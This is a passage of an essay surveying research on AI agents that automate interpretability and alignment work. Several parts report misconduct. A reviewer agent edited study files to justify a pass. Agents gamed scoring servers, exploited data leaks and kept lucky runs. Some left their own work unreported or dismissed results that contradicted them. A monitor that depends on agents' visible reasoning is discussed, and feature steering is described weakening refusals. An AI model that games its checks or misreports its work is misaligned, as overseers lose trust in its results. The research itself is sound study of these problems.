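Researchers more often start from a concept than from a feature, and want to know which feature, if any, represents it. The system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built can search for such features as well as label them. A user supplies groups of prompts, for example in different languages, and the system records how active every feature is on each prompt. It then tests statistically whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others, and discards features whose differences are reliable but tiny. A language model screens the remaining features and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of the candidates. The features it kept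 for five language families, and for code, mathematics and harmful content, were all significantly more active on their own category than on random text.

That is close to what the search selected them for, so an intervention is stronger evidence. The system found a feature related to explosives, and when the researchers turned it down sharply, the model became less likely to refuse a hazardous request. It still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. This was a demonstration on a handful of prompts. The search also needs people to sort the prompts into groups, so they must already have the concept.

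*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agents on this kind of search. Each agent received 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, cats or descriptions of clinical symptoms, and a dictionary of 131,072 features for a larger Gemma 2 model. The agent could write its own test texts and check which features were active on them before submitting one feature per concept. People had already picked out a reference feature for each concept, and the researchers hid these features and the final test texts from the agents.

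They scored each submission in three ways. *Rank* compares how prominent the feature is, among all 131,072, with how prominent the reference feature is. If $r_f$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$ are the average positions of the two on texts that express the concept, with 1 for the most active feature, then

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

so a feature exactly as prominent as the reference gets 100. *Activation* measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from texts that don't, including tricky ones such as an English paragraph about the Portuguese language. A score of 100 means perfect separation, and 0 means no better than chance. For *Steering*, the researchers add the feature's direction $d_f$ to the model's activations as it writes,

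$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_f$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A language model judges how far the concept appears in the output, and the score is the gain over both the unmodified model and a random direction of the same size.

The reference features averaged 85.6 across the three scores. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first among the agents with 65.8, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 65.4. The best agent score on Activation was close to the reference score, at 92.9 against 98.9, but the best on Steering was much lower than the reference, at 31.5 against 57.8.

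Tan and colleagues call causal steering the most rigorous test of autonomous interpretability research. The agents could only measure activations while they searched and could not steer the model to see what happened, so the gap does not show that they are bad at steering. People had taken some of the reference features, including the one for cats, from a public list of features already known for steering. The experiment shows that activations are a poor guide to a feature's effect on output, but not how well an agent would do with a steering tool and a reason to use it.

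Rank can mislead too. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the test texts perfectly and made the model write Portuguese slightly more reliably than the reference feature did. But the submitted feature scored 4 out of 100 on Rank because it was about 49 times further down the list than the reference. Whether the low rank matters depends on what a researcher wants the feature for.

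The agents' mistakes in reading their own results are more troubling. In two cases, an agent designed a good experiment and then ignored the result. In the same Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. It tested its candidate on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms and got a strong activation of 70.25, but it dismissed this as negligible in its report and submitted the feature anyway.

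Opus 5 also did some excellent work. When looking for a cat feature, it found one strongly active on sentences about cats, then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The feature was active on those too, so Opus 5 concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and went on to find the right one. How much an agent searched seems to have mattered less than how carefully it read the results. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 test texts per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 115, yet Kimi scored higher overall. The agents' ranking largely matched their ranking on a general index of AI capability, with a correlation of 0.80, so better models will probably do better at this too.

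### How researchers build and read an attribution graph

To explain an output, researchers need to know how features combine to produce it. An *attribution graph* maps this for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that most recent work on automation uses.

The main difficulty is that MLP blocks are nonlinear, so there is no simple way to divide the credit for a block's output among its inputs. Ameisen and colleagues get round this with a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what an MLP block will output from what goes in, instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. They construct a graph as follows:

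1. They replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders.
2. They run the prompt and hold the attention patterns, and certain scaling factors, at the values they take in the original model.
3. Wherever a transcoder's prediction is off, they add an error term that makes up the difference. On this prompt the replacement now gives exactly the original output.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
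5. They discard the nodes and connections that matter least. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

With everything else held fixed, the contribution in step 4 is a multiplication. A source $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to a target $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If the activation is 4 and the strength is 0.5, the contribution is 2. Adding up the contributions from all sources gives the target's whole input. The sources are words in the prompt, earlier features and the error terms.

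The paper *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents free software for this method and works through the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 completes with "Austin". A researcher starts from a node in the graph, finds the features that contributed most to it, reads the passages that usually activate them, and labels each feature. Several features are about Texas, so the researcher groups them into a *supernode*, a set of features that seem to do the same job. The labelled graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To test this, Hanna and colleagues reversed and amplified the Texas features and turned up the California features, which they had found in a graph for a prompt about Oakland. The model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

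They needed the test because a graph describes the replacement, which may compute the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues found that, without the corrections, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. A graph also doesn't show why attention carried information from one word to another, only what information it carried.

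Software computes an attribution graph, but labelling and grouping its features can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model. It labels each feature, sorts the 50 most influential into groups, fits the rest into those groups where it can, and then merges or drops groups that add nothing. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. It missed the relevant features in two of the other cases, and in the third the graph contained none. Turning these groups off made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. Annotating a small graph costs about five cents, and annotating one with nearly 600 features costs about 60 cents.

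Patel and colleagues also compared the machine's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a judge picked out the feature that belonged to it 81% of the time for the machine's groups and 67% of the time for the human ones. This test favours the machine's groups, because the judge chose among the same kind of written labels that GPT-5 mini had used to form them. When the judge had to pick out passages of text that activate the group, accuracy was about 82% for both.

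The capitals task is also unusually easy to annotate, because GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and can work out from Dallas's location which concepts to look for. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture a structure that human researchers had already worked out. In a more open search, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini annotate graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, used another model to pick the ten most interesting, and found two worth reporting. In one of them, features for rivers were active before the model completed "begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. People would not have looked through 1,000 graphs at an hour or more each, so even a low yield is useful.

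*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) has agents use a graph to answer questions in plain English, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. The agents follow connections through the graph and can steer features along the way. People write the instructions and choose the tools for each type of question. The researchers tested the agents on three tasks that stand in for safety problems: finding irrelevant features that a probe relied on, extracting hidden knowledge from models separately trained to conceal it, and breaking a model's safeguards by intervening on its features. On every task, the system did as well as or better than methods built for that task that don't use the graph.

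This is encouraging for anyone who wants one tool for many jobs. It is weaker evidence that agents can explain circuits, because an agent can extract a secret while misunderstanding how the model hides it. Where the system only matched the alternatives, a team that just wanted the answer would not have needed the graph.

### Explaining circuits whose workings people already know

An explanation of a circuit is hard to grade when nobody knows the right answer. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using 84 small networks that people had built to run known programs. One network outputs, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP block marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Further training had made the networks' weights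 more like those of ordinary models while preserving the known circuits.

An agent received the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It had to describe what each component does, put it in one of five categories, and work out the overall task. Khan and colleagues had the agent observe a component's activity, propose a hypothesis, and then write and run code for an intervention that could refute it. If the hypothesis failed, the agent tried again, up to three times. They also supplied a library of code for common interventions. Two language models marked the descriptions, and the lower mark was used as the score.

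The table's last column comes from a separate trial on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. Other researchers had already found that model's ten-component circuit for adding three numbers.

| Model running the agent | Right category | Description score | Task identified | Code that ran without error | Llama components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
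| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tried |

The category scores are good but not remarkable, since an agent that put every component in the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The description scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are considerably worse. Agents can often identify a component's general function but still get the details wrong.

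When Khan and colleagues checked 17 components by hand, the three leading models' hypotheses almost always followed from what they had observed, but their experiments were less reliable. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half its code crashed, often because of simple mistakes about the shape of an array or the position of the first token. Claude's code almost always ran, but its experiments more often left part of the hypothesis untested.

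Khan and colleagues also removed the testing stage. The share of tasks that Gemini identified fell from 83% to 69%, and Claude's fell from 75% to 65%, while GPT-5.4's fell by only three points. So testing helps, but most of the score comes from a good first guess. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same materials in Claude Code, a general programming agent, without the prescribed procedure. On a subset of 31 tasks, it identified as many as before, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it only observed the network, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the network. Half the explanations were therefore untested, which the task score does not show.

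Gemini, which had identified the most tasks on the small networks, did worst on Llama. It mistook components whose activity correlated with the answer for causes of it, and got seven of the ten wrong. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but they show that success on the small networks does not guarantee success on a real one. Khan and colleagues left out the famous circuit for the Mary and John sentences because an agent may remember the published explanation, a problem that Haklay and colleagues found with a similar agent.

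### Where the agents stall

If 62% of one-shot labels meet a strict human standard, AI labelling is well above the 30% that front-loading needs in the 100-researcher model. Circuits are harder to explain, because an explanation has to get many parts right at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put 79% of components in the right category. If its errors were independent, it would get both parts of a two-part circuit right 62% of the time, and circuits in these tests average about two parts. It would get all 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found right about once in 460 attempts. Interventions ought to catch these errors, so weak validation is the most serious limit on what agents can do now.

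Some of the weakness is probably temporary. Better software can prevent many of the crashes, and a team can give its agents a steering tool and a score that rewards using it. Models are also changing fast. Khan and colleagues published in June 2026, and by September *SAEScientist-Bench* was testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 chose a Portuguese feature that was more active on English, so newer models can still misread clear results.

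Agents have also had a lot of help that these scores do not reflect. Khan and colleagues gave them the correct circuit, and Patel and colleagues chose a task whose intermediate step was already known. None of these tests required an agent to find, explain and validate a circuit in an unfamiliar model by itself. For now, a theorist can reasonably use AI-written labels to decide where to look. Before building on an agent's account of a circuit, the theorist would need to check which interventions the agent ran and whether the results support its conclusions.

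## Whether AI-produced explanations can be checked without experts

Experts who check AI's work have less time for concepts. In the 100-researcher model, AI does routine work each year that would take 100 researchers a year. If checking the work takes a fifth as long as doing it, checking occupies 20 people, which is everyone the front-loading team has on routine work. If it takes half as long, checking occupies 50 people, so the team has to move 30 theorists to checking and ends up with the same split as the even team. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because with ten times the output, the same number of checkers has a tenth as much time for each result.

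*You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that human verification is already the company's main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents. Goodfire considers a backlog of unreviewed experiments fairly harmless because people can work on related questions in the meantime. That is true only while nobody builds on the unreviewed results, but under front-loading, theorists are supposed to build on them.

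### Marking an agent against published circuits

One way to decide whether to trust an agent is to have it redo work that experts have already published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this with six circuits. The smallest has 8 attention heads and helps GPT-2 small complete acronyms. The largest has 64 and helps a bigger model, LLaMA-7B, track which object is in which box. Two others handle the Mary and John sentences, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M.

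The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and examined the components one at a time. It could look at where a head attended, replace a component's output with its output on another prompt, or use the *logit lens*, which shows which words a component's output makes more likely. In each round it read the latest results, wrote several hypotheses that fit them, and chose the next experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

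Haklay and colleagues scored the results in three ways:

1. GPT-5 read the agent's description of each component and picked the closest of the published descriptions. The score is the share of components for which it picked the right one.
2. GPT-5 did the same with the agent's description of each group. The score is the share of the group's components that belong under the description it picked, averaged over groups.
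3. The last score ignores wording and compares only the groupings. Suppose experts divide five heads into a group of three and a group of two, and the agent puts one head from the pair in with the three. The best match between the two groupings agrees on four heads, for a score of 80%.

The agent did fairly well, though it seldom matched the experts perfectly. A much simpler one-shot system did about as well, with Claude writing its description in a single pass from a fixed batch of experimental results. Letting the agent choose its own experiments brought no consistent gain. The extra experiments may have been useless, or the scores may not measure what they added.

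There is good reason to doubt the scores, because some of the published explanations are poorly supported. Earlier researchers called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box task, the published study describes 40 heads as fetching the object from the box in question. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object more than half the time, and one did so in 2% of examples. An agent could get a lower score for describing such a head accurately.

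The agent may also have memorised some answers before the analysis. Without seeing any experimental results, Claude could list the layer, number and role of the heads in the Mary and John circuit. GPT-5, the judge, had memorised parts of it too. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still got some heads wrong. For the box task, Claude had no specific memory of the published circuit but guessed a broadly similar mechanism. Researchers have explained so few behaviours in this detail that an informed guess can score well.

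To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled}$$

On the Mary and John circuit, scores hardly changed at lower noise levels and fell substantially once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so memory alone does not explain them. The steady scores at lower noise could still come from either memory or the evidence. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary". With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the agent sees about 0.4 on "Mary" and 0.4 on some random word. Over ten prompts, only the attention to the right name recurs, so an agent could work out the answer without relying on memory.

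The purpose-built networks that Khan and colleagues used avoid both problems, and AI can do most of the scoring on them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judges' scores for descriptions of a sample of 17 components agreed with human scores at 0.76, compared with 0.83 between two people. But this tests the agent, and an agent that does well on these networks can still be wrong about an unfamiliar one.

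### Swapping heads that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change what the model does. One set of a head's weights, called KQ, determines which tokens it attends to. Another, called OV, determines what information it passes on. The researchers exchange each set separately and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The distance between two heads is

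$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when they are identical.

A grouping is good if heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. If a head's average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its *silhouette score* is

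$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads, and the last two columns also average over repeated runs.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
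| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The AI systems' groups are better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. Results vary a lot between runs, and on acronyms the agent's best run scored 0.30, well above the experts. A team could therefore run an agent many times and keep the best grouping without asking an expert. An agent that repeats a published grouping from memory gets credit only if the heads are interchangeable.

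However, the test doesn't measure whether the descriptions are right. If an agent mixed up the descriptions of the Name Mover Heads and the heads that steer them away from "John", the score would be the same. The test also doesn't cover MLP blocks, and it could mislead about heads. Two heads that barely affect the output will look interchangeable whatever they do, while two that do the same job in different layers may fail the swap because their inputs take different forms.

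Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. Their evidence comes partly from four of the five circuits, where groupings with better silhouette scores also tended to agree better with the experts' groupings. Pythia-160M showed no such relationship, and someone would have to work out whether the swap test or the published grouping is wrong.

### Agents that review other agents' studies

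AI can also check how an agent reached its conclusions. In a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan argued that the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Tan's group at the University of Chicago has built a reviewer called MechEvalAgent, and *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 interpretability studies. People wrote ten of these and agents produced the other 20, of which ten replicated published work and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

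MechEvalAgent reads a study's plan and report, inspects the code and data, and runs the code. It then fills in a yes-or-no checklist. Some items cover coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the results. Others cover reproducibility, for which an AI model starts fresh without the report and tries to get the same results. The rest cover whether the finding generalises to another model, new data or a related task.

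One of the researchers reviewed each study with the same checklist. MechEvalAgent agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 more. In one replication, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which the agent did not report. In another, an agent concluded that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance.

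Running the code was essential. When MechEvalAgent could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, its agreement with the human reviewers fell to about 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The 51 extra failures probably overstate MechEvalAgent's advantage. Bai and colleagues ran every review three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, which lets false alarms accumulate. Some of the disagreements were about minor matters, such as whether repeated blocks of code are redundant. The 20 failures that only people found matter more, because they amount to two for every three studies. In one, an agent reported an effect for a whole set of tasks, but the figure came from translation alone. In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

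Human review took 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took from under half an hour to about an hour. If a person would need two weeks to do such a study, expert review adds about 3% to that time. Three people could then check all the AI work in the 100-researcher model, but checking ten times the output would take nearly 30. An AI reviewer that catches most of the mechanical faults could make a big difference at that scale.

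MechEvalAgent cannot settle what the checklist should mean. It sometimes accepted that a finding generalised because early layers did broadly the same thing in another model, but the human reviewers wanted more evidence. Tan observed in the talk that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a study to generalise. One may ask whether the method works on other tasks, another whether the insight holds in other models. The project did not measure this disagreement, since each of the 30 studies had only one human reviewer. In *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier account of the project, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) acknowledge that other reviewers might not share their idea of generalisation.

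### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

More review helps only if reviewers can recognise mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what happens when they can't, in the context of using AI to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The paper distinguishes *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* tasks, which lack clear criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much many imperfect experiments together show about a model's safety.

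Training an agent on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers then catch 82 of the 100 errors. If training removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 19 errors remain and reviewers catch about 9 of them. About 10 errors now get through instead of 18, but reviewers catch less than half of the errors instead of 82%.

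In this example, training still improves the research. Bowkis and colleagues fear that training could also make errors harder to spot over time, and that agents will make mistakes unlike those reviewers know from human work. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being examined that it is being tested.

Errors can also be correlated. If ten independent studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least one in ten. Automated interpretability is especially vulnerable to correlated errors because a million feature labels may come from one labelling model, one dictionary and one scoring rule, and a replication by the same AI model may repeat the original error.

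In most fields, later work exposes mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on this, because researchers may discover an error only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. This is less of a problem for much of interpretability, because researchers can safely test a feature's label by steering the model. The argument applies more strongly to a conclusion such as "this model has no hidden goal", which researchers would have to infer from many such results.

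Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and testing how much different kinds of help improve the non-experts' judgment. Doing this with agents' circuit explanations would directly show how much expert checking a team could replace. They also warn about letting agents devise their own measures of success, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that optimises for it.

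### Applying a test and choosing one

Running a fixed test on an explanation is routine analysis, but deciding which test it should have to pass is concept work, and that choice can change whether the explanation is accepted. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. By the usual standard, the 12 selected neurons help cause the answer.

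Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the model's preference barely changed. The activations were almost constant across questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular capital. An agent could run either test perfectly, but the two tests lead to opposite conclusions about whether the neurons "store" the answer, so someone has to decide what "store" means before choosing the test.

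Several different explanations can also pass the same test. Yavuz also used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Giving 12 neurons the values they had on the first step alone often made the model prefer "France". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same problem in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuit-level evidence did not hold up when seven defensible choices in the analysis were varied.

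A better test can sometimes distinguish between explanations that pass a weaker one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ or only $B$ reproduces the output perfectly, so a standard faithfulness test cannot distinguish between them. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help either, because they are the same size. But if a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, and the circuit with only $B$ wrongly predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way.

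How much expert time this takes depends on how widely each new test applies. Yavuz's second test works for any claim that a group of neurons holds specific content, so agents could use it to screen thousands of results. The example with $A$ and $B$ is easy because its inventors knew which interventions would distinguish the circuits. In an unfamiliar network, researchers may not realise they need another test until a result puzzles them.

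## AI research that beat human baselines on automatically checked goals

When a program can check whether a result is good, people can use an agent's work without following its reasoning. On such tasks, AI has already gone well beyond routine work. Agents at Anthropic have devised training methods that score higher than those of experienced researchers, and in October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a famous conjecture with a construction that a specialist called completely new. These results are the best evidence against the premise that AI will be slow to come up with new ideas.

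### Learning from a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues gave their agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and they will sometimes reward the wrong answer. Researchers study this on a small scale by having a weak language model teach a stronger one. The teacher labels the training examples but makes many mistakes, and the researcher looks for a training method that lets the student learn the task without learning the mistakes. In this study, the teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the student had four billion.

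In the main experiment, the task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

where $w$ is the teacher's accuracy, $s$ is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and $c$ is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the score is 0.75.

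Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents shared a forum and a store of code, and they could send their predictions to a server that returned a score. Each agent was given a vague hint about where to start, and the agents decided everything after that.

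The comparison favored the agents. The people were adapting published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also worked a combined 800 hours, compared with about 112 for two people working eight-hour days. And because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

Still, some of the methods were inventive. One, which scored 0.93, first uses a probe to find a direction in the student's activations that separates true from false, without using any labels. It then gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agree. The probe is an existing interpretability technique, and the researchers had suggested interpretability tools to one of the agents. Another method, which scored 0.75 and which Wen and colleagues call "alien", keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the student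 already represents the texts. The researchers had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than devising them would have taken.

Not all of the methods worked on other tasks and models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, the best method scores 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems but only 0.47 at judging code, which is still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but harmed performance on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which are much worse for code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences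 caused the weak result, but they also say that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They spotted patterns in the data that gave answers away, kept whichever of many similar runs happened to do best, and used the scoring server to work out some of the test answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it caught these tricks.

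Something similar would happen in interpretability if a team gave agents a score for explanations and let them work unsupervised. The labelling agent that reworded one label 45 times was already tending toward this behaviour, even with far less freedom.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test of the same idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten ways language models misbehave, including flattering the user, lying, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small open model. For each attempt, an agent wrote up its proposed method before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and then received a score.

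The score came from three to five public benchmarks. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. A method that closes 64% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on the third has an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 16%. This makes it hard to do well by exploiting one benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and an AI monitor read the code to make sure the agent wasn't using test data or copying from a stronger model.

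The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. The recruits had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

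Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people wrote one proposal and never got to improve it, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with only about four human ideas per failure. If the agents' ideas were no better than the people's, so that each of these roughly 154 ideas was equally likely to score highest, an agent would still win 97% of the time, and would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time. Winning on all seven is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of a typical idea. Noise also tends to inflate the best of 150 scores.

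A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for people. This exaggerates the difference, because the agents' figure is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

For a laboratory, though, producing many ideas may be enough, even if most are bad, as long as a program can pick out the good ones. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training of the small models, while the study paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

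A trial on a production model was more encouraging. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, before Opus had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit covering all ten failures. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, had closed 72%. Sonnet was optimising directly for the audit, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

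The monitor found little cheating this time. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), most of them from agents that re-ran the same method hoping for a lucky score. None of the flagged methods became the reported method for any failure. The monitor depends partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, which future models may not do.

### What human direction added

One argument for front-loading is that people's concepts will steer later AI work. Both projects tested a small version of this by varying what the agents started with.

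| Task | Starting point | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | A different vague direction for each of nine agents | No direction | Much better: 0.97, against a little under 0.69 |
| Weak-to-strong | Specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance | Vague directions | Much worse |
| Alignment failures | One researcher's specific idea per team, 30 runs | No human idea, 30 runs | About the same |
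| Jailbreaks only | Five researchers' specific ideas, one per agent, 7 runs | No human idea, 7 runs | No gain |

The weak-to-strong agents benefited from different starting points, without which they all soon settled on a few approaches. But the directions they received had little detail. One agent was told that it might use interpretability tools, and another that it might reweight the data. Writing such a list doesn't require years of theory. The specific ideas failed partly because many of them sounded good but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them wasted time finding out. Wen and colleagues took this result from their development logs and did not confirm it at full scale.

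In the alignment study, a team given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before improving it or dropping it for something that clearly worked better. These teams did about as well as those that chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different ideas on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) widened the search at first. Chen and colleagues measured breadth on a scale from 0 bits, where all recent methods belong to one family, to 3 bits, where they are spread evenly over eight. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and later in the run every kind of team was near 0.4.

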